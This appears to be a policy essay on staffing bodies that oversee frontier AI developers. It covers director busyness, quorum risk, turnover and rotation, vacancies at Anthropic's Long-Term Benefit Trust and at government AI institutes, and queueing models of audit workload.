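Economists have studied for decades whether directors who sit on many boards do a worse job. The best-known evidence that they do comes from *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?* (Fich and Shivdasani, 2006), which followed about 500 large US industrial companies from 1989 to 1995. It called a board busy if most of its outside directors held three or more directorships. Companies with busy boards had lower profits, and the ratio of their market value to the book value of their assets was about 4% lower.

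Their result on firing chief executives is more relevant to oversight. Boards are normally more likely to replace a chief executive after poor performance, but this effect was weaker for busy boards. Even busy boards with a majority of independent directors responded no more strongly than boards dominated by insiders. Share prices tended to rise when a busy director left. When a director became busy by accepting another seat, share prices tended to fall at the companies they already served.

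*Too Busy to Mind the Business?* (Ferris, Jagannathan and Pritchard, 2003), a study of directors at more than 3,000 US companies in 1995, had reached a more favorable conclusion. Directors with several seats did not avoid committee work, and their companies were no more likely to face lawsuits for securities fraud. The study found no case for limiting the number of seats. It also found that directors of successful companies attracted more appointments, so a long list of seats may be a sign of ability.

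The two studies measured different things, and both could be right. A single busy director may do little harm if colleagues have time to read the board papers and ask questions, but when most of the board is busy, nobody may have time to do so. For an oversight body, this suggests paying more attention to the share of overcommitted members than to the busiest individual.

Two later studies examined audit committees, the board committees that oversee a company's financial reports. In *Busyness, Expertise, and Financial Reporting Quality of Audit Committee Chairs and Financial Experts*, Tanyi and Smith (2015) found that companies tended to have lower-quality financial reports when their audit committee chairs and financial experts held more such posts at other companies. One common measure of quality is abnormal accruals, the part of reported profit that comes from accounting adjustments and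 that the company's normal business can't explain. Large abnormal accruals can be a sign that managers are making the results look better than they are.

In *Does Overlapping Membership on Audit and Compensation Committees Improve a Firm's Financial Reporting Quality?*, Chandar, Chang and Zheng (2012) found that companies where some directors sat on both committees had better reporting by a similar measure. A plausible reason is that a director who knows how executives earn their bonuses also knows which figures they might want to inflate. The benefit did not keep growing as the overlap increased, so a few shared members may be better than two nearly identical committees.

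These findings apply only loosely to AI. The studies are observational, and a company in trouble may attract a different kind of director. Market value and accruals also don't measure whether a committee would notice a dangerous model. Corporate directors have standardized accounts, an outside auditor and usually a support staff, while a safety committee may be reading a kind of test result that didn't exist a year earlier. Lack of time probably does more damage on a safety committee, but no study seems to have measured this.

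The finding about chairs probably carries over best, since a chair decides what the other members discuss and for how long. The finding about shared committees supports giving a safety committee one or two members who know the company's budget and launch plans. OpenAI's committee has three such members out of five. The usual definition of a busy director carries over worst because it counts only corporate seats, so a professor who runs a large department and chairs one safety committee would not qualify as busy.

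### When too few members can meet

A quorum is the minimum number of members who must take part for a committee's decision to count. In this invented example, which does not describe OpenAI's rules, a committee has five members and a quorum of three. Each member has an 80% chance of being free at short notice. For now, their absences are independent, meaning that one member's absence does not make another's more or less likely.

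The committee fails to meet if two or fewer members are free. The chance that exactly two are free is 10 × 0.8² × 0.2³, or 5.12%, because there are ten ways to choose the two. The chance that only one is free is 0.64%, and the chance that none are is 0.03%. The total chance that the committee fails to meet is therefore 5.8%.

If one member has a conflict of interest and may not count toward the quorum, the committee needs three of the remaining four, and the chance of failure rises to 18.1%. If a second member is recused, all three remaining members must be free, and the committee fails almost half the time.

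| Situation | Chance of failing to meet | Expected failures in 12 urgent meetings |
|---|---|---|
| No recusals | 5.8% | 0.7 |
| One member recused | 18.1% | 2.2 |
| Two members recused | 48.8% | 5.9 |
| One member recused, one alternate added | 5.8% | 0.7 |
| No recusals, but three members share another commitment | 12.1% | 1.5 |

The last row drops the weakest assumption, that members' availability is independent. Three of the five members also sit on another board, which has a 10% chance of needing all three on the day of the urgent meeting. If it does, at most two members are left and the committee can't meet. This more than doubles the chance of failure, from 5.8% to 12.1%, even though each member still has an 80% chance of being free overall. A survey of individual members' availability would therefore not reveal the added risk.

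Real committees can have the same problem without sharing a board. Professors have exams in the same weeks, and specialists in one field go to the same conferences. An incident at a developer may occupy several members in their other posts just when the committee needs them. If a developer signs a contract with a university, every member who works there may have to recuse themselves at the same time.

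Some organizations count recused members toward the quorum but don't let them vote. This makes meetings easier to hold but leaves the decision to fewer people. A quorum also doesn't guarantee that anyone present understands the subject. If only one of the five members can judge a cybersecurity test, the committee will lack that person or a quorum 22% of the time, even if nobody is recused and absences are independent.

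### Rules for assigning posts

A limit on outside posts should be based on the days they take rather than the number of posts. One corporate board may take 10 days a year and another 40, and neither compares with running a university department. A body can ask each candidate to list every post, the days it takes and its busiest months, and then appoint only those who have enough time left. Under New York Stock Exchange rules, a director may serve on the audit committees of more than three public companies, but the board must decide whether this impairs the director's work and disclose its conclusion. A safety committee could do the same for any member with two or more oversight posts.

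A committee also needs a limit on how many of its members share another post. A committee of five with a quorum of three can still meet with two members absent, so no more than two should sit together on another board or work for the same employer. In general, the limit is the number of members minus the quorum. OpenAI's committee would exceed this limit if its quorum were three, because three of its members sit on the company's board. It could add members from outside the board or avoid meeting at the same time as the board, though scheduling would not help with recusals or shared blind spots.

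Before accepting a seat, members should commit to a number of days that includes reading time and emergencies. Suppose a director has 40 days a year for an organization like OpenAI. If the nonprofit's board takes 12, the company's board another 12 and regular committee work 10, only six are left for incidents. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI on one incident. A committee member wouldn't need to do the whole investigation, but a second serious incident in the same year could easily require more than the six days. The chair will need more days than the other members, and the body should pay for the extra days or provide staff who can take over some of the work.

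Alternates are substitutes whom the body appoints and clears in advance. In the example, adding one alternate fully offsets one recusal. The alternate must have the missing skill, though, since a lawyer can't stand in for the only member who understands cyber tests. The alternate should also have different outside commitments from the member they replace. Alternates need time to keep up with the committee's work, because someone who hasn't read its papers for six months can't help much over a holiday weekend. Five days a year for briefings might be enough. A body like the EU's panel, whose members may not delegate their responsibilities, would have to provide for alternates in its rules before an emergency.

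Finally, the body should publish a register of recusals. Each entry should list the member, the conflict, the matters it covers, the post in which the recusal applies, the start and end dates, and who takes over the work. Christiano's entry would show that his recusal applies at the government center, which would have to name a replacement for his evaluation work. The entry should also specify what happens when the committee discusses the center's own findings. An entry that would reveal an unreleased model can stay private until the release, as long as someone outside the committee holds a dated copy.

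Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to report how directors manage their loyalties to two boards, including any conflicts that arose and what the directors decided. A register of such conflicts would provide much of that information and also show how much working time a committee loses to them. If a member has to withdraw from a quarter of the year's decisions, the committee should stop counting that person as a full member and look for a successor.

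## Planning for turnover and rotation

Turnover is the share of members or staff who leave in a year. Managers don't plan most of these departures, and finding a successor is much harder with a month's notice than with a year's. Rotation is the planned replacement of the people or firm assigned to one developer. Assessors who rotate usually stay with the body and move to another developer, so colleagues can still ask them what their old notes mean.

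### What a departing assessor takes along

After a year with one developer, an assessor knows which internal dashboard is unreliable, what the project code names refer to and where the safety team keeps its test logs. The assessor can write some of this down for the next person, but will find it harder to record why a confident answer in an interview seemed wrong.

Departures also end working relationships. A developer's employees are more likely to explain an awkward problem to someone they have dealt with before, and a newcomer may wait days for an answer that a predecessor got by phone. The developer can also end the relationship, as when OpenAI dismissed METR's technical contact from the Hugging Face investigation.

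An unfinished inquiry may be the most damaging loss when an assessor leaves. For example, a developer might promise to repair a gap in its records by March, and the assessor who asked for the repair might resign in February. Unless somebody else knows when the repair is due and why it was requested, the developer can miss the deadline without anyone noticing. If the assessor then joins that developer, the body may also have to replace some of its tests and sampling methods, because the assessor knows them.

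Rotation causes milder versions of the losses that turnover does, which a body accepts in exchange for fresh scrutiny. An assessor who believed an explanation last year may find it awkward to reject it this year, and one who eats lunch with the developer's staff may start to see problems as they do. A successor has no earlier conclusion to defend. Rotation can also improve the departing assessor's work, because they know someone else will soon read their files.

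### Half a person-year for each departure

The invented body of twelve assessors has 1,980 person-days a year for its five developers and needs 2,400. Suppose three assessors leave in a year, a turnover of 25%. Each post stays empty for three months, and the new assessor then works at half output for six. The body loses a quarter of a person-year to the vacancy and another quarter to the learning period, so each departure removes 82.5 of the 165 days an assessor normally provides.

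Three departures reduce capacity by 12.5%, from 1,980 to about 1,733 person-days. The lost 247.5 person-days are about the time needed for four release checks. The shortfall grows from 420 to 667 person-days, and utilization rises from 121% to 139%.

The vacancy and learning period that follow a departure fall within one calendar year only if the person leaves in the first three months. If someone resigns in September, they last until the following June. But if three people leave every year, about as much lost time carries over into each year as out of it, and 12.5% is a fair average.

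The result depends on how quickly the body can hire. Capacity would drop to about 1,609 person-days if either posts stayed empty for six months or newcomers needed a full year to reach normal output, which is plausible for someone who has never audited a frontier developer. These figures leave out the time colleagues spend recruiting and teaching.

With turnover at 25%, the body needs 17 assessors to do 2,400 person-days of work, because each post yields about 144 days a year. Without turnover, each post would yield 165 days and the body would need 15 assessors.

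The loss in one subject can also be much larger than the 12.5% average. If the only biologist leaves in January, the body can test five releases for dangerous biological capabilities that year instead of 11, and none in the first three months, whatever developers release.

Rotation loses much less working time than departures do. If three assessors a year swap developers, and each spends two months at half output while learning the new company's systems, they lose about 41 person-days in total. That is a sixth of the loss from three departures, and the body doesn't have to recruit anyone.

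### Empty seats at Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The best-documented vacancies in AI oversight are at Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees hold no stake in the company, advise its leaders on AI's risks and can elect most of its board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The Trust started with five in 2023 but has not had five since December of that year.

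| Date | Change | Trustees afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Jason Matheny leaves | 4 |
| April 2024 | Paul Christiano leaves | 3 |
| June 2025 | Richard Fontaine joins | 4 |
| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joins, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson leave | 3 |
| July 2026 | Ben Bernanke joins | 4 |
| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves | 3 |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs joins | 4 |

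The first two trustees to leave Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust did so because of other commitments. Matheny ran RAND, a research organization that works on AI policy, and left to avoid possible conflicts of interest. Christiano left for a job at what was then the US AI Safety Institute. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) quotes an Anthropic statement that the trustees would elect replacements "in due course." Anthropic announced the first replacement, the national security expert Fontaine, about 18 months after Matheny left.

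The second seat stayed empty for about 21 months, until Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joined in January 2026. Bahl and Robinson, who had both served since the beginning, ended their terms at the same time, leaving the Trust with one fewer member (Anthropic, 2026). Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, filled one of their seats six months later (Anthropic). The other stayed empty for nine months.

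The Trust has five seats, which gave it 170 seat-months to fill between December 2023 and October 2026. About a third of these (56) were vacant. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported that one seat was still open after Stubbs's appointment. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reported in November that the Trust was still meant to have five trustees, so the company hasn't formally settled for a smaller group.

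It isn't clear that the vacancies did any harm. The trustees continued to appoint directors to Anthropic's board, which is their main formal task, and they may have preferred a slow search to a poor choice. The company's board had spent a year looking for the first five trustees. But if a good search takes that long, a body that starts one only after a resignation will have an empty seat for a year.

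The gaps also changed the Trust's expertise. Christiano specializes in aligning AI with human intentions, while the four current trustees built their careers in global health, national security, economics and astrophysics. Stubbs uses AI tools daily in his research and has written about whether scientists can reproduce AI-assisted results. That experience is useful but much less specialized than Christiano's. Anthropic still lists AI safety first among the fields that trustees should know. A body that tracks only vacancies could fill every seat without noticing that it had lost expertise it needs.

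One resignation from the company's board had a clearer effect, because on paper it left the Trust without a majority for more than four months. Jay Kreps, a director whom the Trust had appointed, stepped down in May 2026, according to a comment on Stein-Perlman's post. By October 7, the board had three directors elected by the Trust, three elected by shareholders, and one empty seat for the Trust to fill. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that the chief executive can break a tie. Directors don't always vote in blocs, and the Trust kept its right to fill the seat.

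### New leaders at the government institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), successor to the institute that Christiano joined, had an even less settled year. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to lead it, but quickly replaced him with Chris Fall. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department changed its mind while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relays a different account from The Washington Post, in which officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. If that is right, someone should have checked his employment history against the White House's requirements before offering him the job.

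Chris Fall resigned as CAISI director after three months, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on July 20, the same month as the attack on Hugging Face. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a department official described his appointment as an interim arrangement from the start. Arvind Raman, who already ran CAISI's parent agency, became acting director while he looked for a permanent one. An interim head can keep tests running, but has less reason to start a two-year hiring plan and less standing to negotiate with a developer over access.

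Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had three leaders in about a year. Adam Beaumont, the chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Oliver Ilott as interim director in autumn 2025 (Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). In August 2026 Beaumont returned to GCHQ and Henry de Zoete became director, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). De Zoete had helped set up the institute, so he already knew something about how it worked.

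A change of leader can also change what a body examines. In *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, Hersey (2025) took Beaumont's appointment as a sign that AISI was moving from safety toward security and defense. If a new director moves staff to other subjects, the body can abandon a line of inquiry even if every assessor who worked on it stays.

AISI has lost senior technical and policy people too. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reported that Nitarshan Rajkumar, a founding member of AISI, left the civil service in August 2024 after two years as a policy adviser. In *Reflections on AISI*, a research director who had come from DeepMind announced that he was leaving after about two years, for family reasons, and would start an alignment research nonprofit. He called AISI his favorite job to date, so better management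 might not have kept him.

None of these cases shows how many assessors leave each year. Journalists cover the departures of directors and founders but rarely those of engineers, even if an engineer's departure delays more tests. A body should record departures by role and skill, and how long each post stays empty.

### Moves to the developers

Cuéllar left Anthropic's Trust in August 2026, after about seven months as a trustee, to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. He now reports to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. In January he had expected to spend the second half of the year running academic programs at Stanford, so even a member's sincere plans are a poor basis for a staffing forecast.

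Outsiders can't tell when the idea of a job first came up. If it came up while he was still helping to oversee the company, he had a conflict of interest from that day, whether or not it affected anything he did. His move doesn't prove that he was lenient as a trustee, and companies have good reasons to want people who understand oversight.

A Carnegie Endowment report from November 2026 shows how often people in this small field change jobs. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists 18 authors and advisers, and its notes give new affiliations for six of them. Two went to frontier developers, with Cuéllar joining Anthropic and Dean Ball, a policy researcher, joining OpenAI. Two others went to the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, one to the Ada Lovelace Institute, and one to California's emergency services office.

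Six moves among 18 people isn't an annual turnover rate. The notes don't include the dates of the moves, one of the six had previously been independent, and people who write a report together may never have meant to stay in their jobs. The example is more useful for showing where people go. Four of the six went to other public-interest organizations, so the field may have kept their expertise even though their old employers lost it.

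### What rotation does to financial audits

Accountants have much more experience with rotation. In the United States, the lead partner on a public company's audit must hand over to another partner after five years and stay away for five more. The firm can stay indefinitely. In 2011, the audit regulator considered requiring firms to rotate too, but it later dropped the idea.

In the EU, a lead audit partner may serve a listed company for up to seven years. An audit firm must generally leave after ten and wait four years before it can return, although national governments may allow a longer stay if the company invites competing bids or hires a second auditor.

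*Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) used data from China, where the partners who sign an audit must rotate after five years. Most researchers can see only a company's final accounts, but these data also included profits before the audit, which showed when auditors had made the company correct its figures. Corrections were more common in a departing partner's last year and in a new partner's first year.

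The first-year result suggests that newcomers notice more, and the last-year result suggests that partners are more careful when they know someone is about to inherit their work. More corrections don't always mean a better audit, and the study found the increase only around the handover. Still, the study is fairly good evidence that rotating individuals can improve scrutiny.

Evidence on rotating whole firms is less encouraging. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran and colleagues, 2015) studied Italy, where listed companies had to change audit firms after nine years. Outgoing firms charged about 7% more than normal in their final year. New firms charged about 16% less than normal in their first year, presumably to win the work, but later charged more than normal. The quality of the companies' reported profits was lower in the first three years after a change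 than in the new firm's later years.

The two studies used different countries and measures, so comparing them doesn't show which kind of rotation is better. But the difference in their results makes sense, because a firm that rotates its partners keeps its files and the junior staff who know the client, whereas a new firm may inherit some documents but few of the people who understand them.

Replacing firms would also be difficult in frontier AI because there are so few. If a developer had to drop METR, for example, the organizations able to replace it might already be working for that developer or have conflicts of interest. Forced changes make more sense once several evaluators can do the same work. Until then, a body can get some fresh scrutiny by having an outsider recheck a few of its important conclusions.

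Five years may also be the wrong limit. An accounting partner who serves for five years completes five annual audits. An assessor at the hypothetical body who worked on every audit, release and incident at one developer would complete 30 tasks in the same period, so familiarity might develop sooner. On the other hand, few assessors would stay long enough for the limit to matter. If a quarter of them leave each year and everyone is equally likely to go, only about 24% will still be there after five years. A body with that much turnover already replaces its assessors often, and maintaining continuity is a more urgent problem.

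### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The closest precedent for an assessor who works inside an AI company is the resident inspector of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). These inspectors have offices at the nuclear plants they oversee. Plant owners must give them immediate access equivalent to that of regular employees and may not warn staff that an inspector is coming, so inspectors can see how people work when they aren't expecting a visit.

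Working at one plant for years gives inspectors detailed knowledge but makes it harder to stay detached, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) limits how long they may stay there, generally to seven years. Inspectors are NRC employees, so those who reach the limit leave the plant but remain on the regulator's staff. The NRC's regional offices send specialists for subjects that the inspectors can't cover alone.

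Assessors inside AI companies will be harder to rotate than NRC inspectors. Reactors change slowly, and an inspector can use established procedures at the next plant. A frontier developer may replace its main model several times a year, and two developers may organize their records in completely different ways. AI companies also compete fiercely, and an assessor who moves directly from Anthropic to OpenAI will know about Anthropic's unreleased models. Anthropic may object even if the assessor never mentions them.

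Giving an assessor a few months of other work between two developers would reduce that risk. The assessor could design tests or train new colleagues during those months, so the body wouldn't lose all of that time. It would still need someone else to cover the second developer in the meantime, which is easy for an agency with many inspectors but difficult for a nonprofit with six people at one company.

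Two or three years might be a reasonable first limit for an assessor who works at a developer every day. No study supports that exact figure, but the body could start with it and compare what new and experienced assessors find.

### When every term ends at once

The EU's Scientific Panel could lose all its members at once at the start of June 2028, when all 60 terms end. An 11-week alert that relies on a company's records would have to start by mid-March 2028 to finish before then. The panel could start one later, but different members might have to vote on it, and the three people who had read the records might be gone.

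Renewal can prevent most of this damage. If the European Commission renewed 40 members and replaced 20, the returning members would have enough votes to pass an alert and could teach the newcomers how the panel works. If it replaced everyone, the new panel might need six months to get started, as the first one did. The Commission should ask members about their plans by late 2027, so it has time to recruit for the skills the panel is about to lose.

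But renewing the terms would only postpone the problem, because all 60 would end together again in 2030. Renewal also gives members who want a second term a reason to avoid displeasing the Commission, which decides whether they get one. This matters because the panel's duties include telling Commission staff that they may have missed a risk.

Staggered terms, which end in different years, ensure that a panel always has experienced members. If the 60 terms ended in three groups of 20, 40 members would remain at every changeover even if the Commission renewed nobody. To introduce staggered terms, the Commission would probably have to change its implementing regulation, which now gives every member two years. It would also have to recruit more often, which takes staff time.

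Anthropic plans to stagger its directors' terms once most of its co-founders are gone and their special voting shares no longer exist, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The directors will then divide into three groups with three-year terms. Companies once used staggered boards to resist hostile takeovers, because a buyer couldn't replace all the directors at once. Most large US companies have since returned to annual elections, which make directors more responsive to shareholders.

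Staggered terms on an oversight body make it harder for a new government or company leadership to replace all its critics at once, but they also make it slower to remove members who do poor work. The body should therefore have a separate way to dismiss members for neglect or an undisclosed conflict of interest before their term ends.

The Trust has a further reason to avoid simultaneous departures, because its trustees elect their successors. If all of them left at once, nobody would remain to choose new ones in the usual way. Its one-year terms are renewable in practice, since three of the founding trustees served more than two years. A self-electing body could protect itself by requiring members to stay until their successors have started.

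### How to keep knowledge and people

Staggered terms suit panels and boards, but a testing team is more likely to lose people through resignation. If a tester gives one month's notice and hiring takes three months, the successor arrives too late for a handover, so the body needs another team member who already knows the developer.

The hypothetical body shows how much this helps. Three of its twelve assessors can leave in 220 different combinations. If each combination is equally likely, the chance that at least one of the five developers is left with no assessor who knows it is as follows.

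| Assessors who know each developer | Chance of losing all of them in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 84% |
| 2 | 23% |
| 3 | 2% |

For the last row, five teams of three need 15 people, so at least three of the twelve assessors would have to cover two developers, which may cause confidentiality problems. Two assessors per developer is easier. If keeping a deputy informed takes ten days a year, five deputies would use 50 person-days, or about 3% of the 1,733 available. Real departures also tend to cluster, because friends follow each other to a new employer or leave the same bad manager, so the true risks are probably higher.

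If rotation is planned, an outgoing assessor could overlap with the successor for ten days, introducing them to people at the developer and going through every unresolved question. Three such handovers a year would take 30 person-days of the outgoing assessors' time, far less than the 247.5 person-days lost to three departures.

The body should also rotate one person at a time. In a team of three that replaces one member each year, everyone serves for three years and two people always know the developer. Replacing the whole team at once would bring fresher scrutiny, but the developer's staff would know much more about the company's past promises than anyone on the new team.

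Cooling-off periods, which bar people from certain jobs for a time, address the conflict of interest more than the work lost when someone leaves. In the United States, an audit firm generally can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that audit for the firm within the previous year. Bank examiners who have had a senior role in examining a bank must usually wait a year before they can work for it. A similar rule at Anthropic's Trust would have kept Cuéllar out of the company's management until August 2027.

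Frontier developers are among the main employers in this field, so candidates may refuse an oversight job if a cooling-off period would keep them from working at several of those companies later. The period should normally cover only the developer a person has assessed, and it should last longer for people who worked inside that developer. If the body wants someone to turn down work for a year, it may need to pay part of the lost salary.

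Agreements that stop people from taking a new job can also be hard to enforce. California, home to both Anthropic and OpenAI, makes most of them unenforceable. The US accounting rule avoids this problem by restricting the audit firm instead of the person. An AI oversight body could similarly refuse to assess a developer for a year after that developer hires one of its assessors. But if very few other bodies can do the work, the developer might welcome the refusal.

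Retention pay, a bonus for staying until a certain date, is meant to prevent departures. Each departure costs the hypothetical body $165,000 of work at the assumed $2,000 per person-day, though the body saves three months' salary while the post is empty. Offering all twelve assessors a $25,000 bonus would cost $300,000 and would have to prevent nearly two of the three departures to pay for itself. The money might be better spent on a larger bonus for the only biologist, because nobody else on the staff can do that work.

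Retention bonuses won't keep everyone. They can't match a large grant of shares in a developer, and they wouldn't have changed the family plans of AISI's research director. They work best when they fall due at a convenient time, such as after an annual audit. If all twelve fall due on the same day, they will create another date on which everyone might leave.

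## Scheduling audits to prevent overload

Releases and incidents can bunch together. Within about ten days in late August and early September 2026, OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face attack and began releasing GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1. A body overseeing both companies would have had three large jobs at once, even if its total workload for the year looked reasonable.

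### Enough days in the year, too few in the month

Financial auditors face this problem because so many companies close their books on December 31. In *Auditors' Responses to Workload Imbalance and the Impact on Audit Quality*, Heo, Kwon and Tan counted the South Korean companies where auditors were doing fieldwork on each day in early 2015. The count was one on January 2, 425 on February 11, and two on March 27.

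Those auditors at least knew when the peak would come. Evaluators of AI models get short notice of releases and none of incidents.

The 17 assessors in the hypothetical body provide about 2,454 person-days a year after turnover, or 223 in each of the year's eleven four-week working periods. Demand is 2,400 a year, an average of 218 per period, but it can be much higher in a single period. If three developers release models in the same four weeks (180 person-days), a fourth has an incident (40), and half of an annual audit falls due (100), the work comes to 320 person-days, or 143% of the time available. A quiet month afterwards doesn't help much, because the three models are already on the market and the assessors can't use the spare days to test models that don't exist yet.

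An audit body's workload swings more when it oversees only a few developers. Stein and colleagues class the resources of public bodies as inflexible, but they consider this acceptable for cybersecurity audits in nuclear energy, where a few large companies dominate the industry. That reasoning suits work with a regular timetable, but when five developers choose their own release dates, a single release can take more than a quarter of the body's time for four weeks. The peaks and troughs would even out more across 50 smaller clients.

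### How waiting time grows with utilization

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, explains why a body needs spare time even when its total capacity matches its total workload. In the simplest queue, one team does one job at a time, in order of arrival. Jobs arrive at random around a steady average rate, and their lengths also vary at random. If utilization is *u*, the average wait before work starts, measured in average job lengths, is *u* / (1 − *u*). The denominator is the share of the team's time left over for clearing any backlog.

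The table applies the formula to a team of four that needs 15 working days for a typical release check of 60 person-days. The last column shows how many assessors the invented body would need to stay at or below each level of utilization.

| Utilization | Average wait, in job lengths | Average wait for a 15-day job | Assessors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 35 working days | 24 |
| 85% | 5.7 | 85 working days | 20 |
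| 95% | 19 | 285 working days | 18 |

Raising utilisation from 85% to 95% requires two fewer posts but more than triples the wait. At 100% or more, the formula no longer applies because the backlog keeps growing. The twelve-person body, at 139%, would fall another 667 person-days behind every year.

At a target of 85%, the body needs 2,400 / 0.85, or about 2,824 person-days of capacity. Each post yields about 144 days after turnover, so the body needs 19.6 posts, or 20 assessors rather than 12. No study establishes 85% as the right target for AI oversight. A body that expects sharper peaks might choose 70% and hire 24 assessors.

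The table overstates waits in some respects. If every job took the same time, the average wait would be half as long. If five teams took jobs from one queue at 85% utilization, the average wait would fall from 5.7 job lengths to about 0.9, or 13 working days. But that assumes any team can take any job, which isn't true of specialist tests. A manager can also schedule the annual audits, so 1,000 of the 2,400 person-days of work don't arrive at random.

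In other respects the model understates the overload. It treats each arrival as independent, but developers may rush to respond to each other's launches, and one incident can prompt questions at several companies. It also assumes that every job stays in the queue until the body can do it. Developers are unlikely to hold a launch for 85 working days, so in practice the body skips or shortens the check.

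Suppose the model is changed so that a release goes unchecked if it arrives while the team is busy. No backlog would form, but a single team would miss a share *u* / (1 + *u*) of releases. At 85%, one team would miss 46% of releases, and five teams sharing the work would still miss 22%.

### What researchers have observed under heavy workloads

The best evidence on overload comes from financial audits and food inspections, where researchers can compare busy periods with quiet ones.

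In *The Effect of Workload Compression on Audit Quality*, López and Peters (2012) studied 8,384 annual observations of companies from 2006 to 2009. Companies with December year-ends, whose auditors were in their busy season, had larger abnormal accruals, which the audit committee studies also used as a sign of weaker reporting. They were also more likely to meet or beat certain earnings benchmarks, which can also be a sign that managers adjusted the figures. Both patterns were stronger when more of the auditor's clients shared the same year-end. However, accruals are an indirect measure of audit quality, and companies that choose December may differ from others in ways unrelated to their auditors.

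Heo and colleagues had more detailed data, because Korean law requires audit firms to disclose hours by rank and the dates of fieldwork. The researchers defined a firm's busy season as the period when it was doing fieldwork for more than a fifth of its clients at once. About two-thirds of the 1,016 audits they studied for 2014 took place mostly in the busy season. Errors later came to light in 14.8% of the accounts from those audits, compared with 10.1% of the others. After adjusting for differences between the companies, they found that the odds of an error were about 19% higher in the busy season.

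When the researchers counted only material errors, meaning ones big enough to matter to investors, they no longer found an effect. This may be because they had fewer cases, 91 instead of 134, or because overloaded auditors let small errors go but still catch the big ones.

In the same data, fieldwork lasted an average of 7.1 days in the busy season and 8.3 days at other times. Senior auditors worked an estimated 12.4 hours a day on busy-season audits, but these audits still got fewer hours from senior auditors than others of similar size. Quality suffered less when senior and junior auditors did a larger share of the work, but not when partners did. One plausible reason is that a partner reviewing a file can't assess evidence that was never collected.

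Inspectors' daily schedules also affect what they record. Ibanez and Toffel (2020), in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, analyzed food-safety inspections of restaurants and similar businesses. Inspectors recorded fewer violations when they had already spent more of the day inspecting, and when a visit might make them finish late. They recorded more after visiting a place with many violations. The sample covered 12,017 inspections (*Online Supplement to How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*). Inspectors made no more than three visits on most days, so this was tiredness from an ordinary workload.

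An earlier draft, *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (2017), estimated the size of these effects. Each successive inspection in a day yielded 3.15% fewer violations, so an inspector would record about 9% fewer on the fourth visit than on the first. Inspections that might run past the end of the shift yielded 5.07% fewer. Ibanez and Toffel checked whether inspectors left the cleaner places for later and found that this did not explain the decline.

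The final article estimates that inspectors could, at best, detect 11% more violations if the effects of the daily schedule were removed and the extra strictness that follows a bad inspection were doubled. Better schedules alone would therefore yield a smaller increase.

### What auditors say about their own work

Surveys can explain why quality falls, but they depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Persellin, Schmidt and colleagues questioned 776 current and former auditors for *Auditor Perceptions of Audit Workloads, Audit Quality, and Job Satisfaction* (2018; final version in *Accounting Horizons*, 2019). Respondents averaged 65 hours a week in their last busy season and 80 in the worst week. Over half thought quality began to fall above 60 hours, while 29% thought hours made no difference.

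Some of the auditors' examples are more alarming than the averages. One auditor's team had trouble getting documents for its sample, so it drew a new one, hoping those documents would be easier to find. A senior manager described issuing a report even though staff had basically not done one of the most critical sections. The manager was comfortable that the accounts were not misstated, and blamed the failure on the workload of an employee who later did good work with fewer clients.

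The sample has clear limits. Persellin and colleagues sent the survey to graduates of three universities, and 22% completed it. Most of the auditors worked in Texas, 87% were from the four largest firms, and only 12 were partners. People with strong feelings about their hours may also have been more likely to answer.

Unlike some other research, Perry (2015) did not find a consistently significant effect of workload pressure on auditors' judgment, although average judgment tended to be worse under pressure.

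### Whether these results apply to AI audits

No one seems to have done a similar study of AI assessors, and it would be difficult. Financial researchers can count errors that companies later correct, but there is no comparable record of the dangerous capabilities that evaluators missed.

The direction of the effect probably carries over to AI audits, but its size probably does not. AI assessors under pressure can also choose easier evidence, take a developer's word for something or leave a section unfinished, and they often have less experience and fewer agreed standards to fall back on. A food inspection takes about an hour, so a decline over four visits is weak evidence of how much quality would fall during an audit that lasts weeks. The Korean comparison is between busy and quiet periods at established firms with several layers of review, and most AI evaluators have nothing like that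 structure.

Financial auditors surveyed by Persellin and colleagues ranked understaffing as the greatest obstacle to a good audit and lack of technical expertise as one of the smallest. AI evaluators might well reverse that order. If so, extra time would help less than the financial studies suggest, because assessors without the right training can't judge the results even when they are rested.

A manager can act on some of the findings without knowing the exact size of the effect. An assessor judging 40 safety claims should spread the work over several days, and an important interview shouldn't start an hour before the workday ends. If an assessor goes straight from a badly run developer to a better one, a colleague should check a few findings from the second visit, in case the first made the assessor unusually strict.

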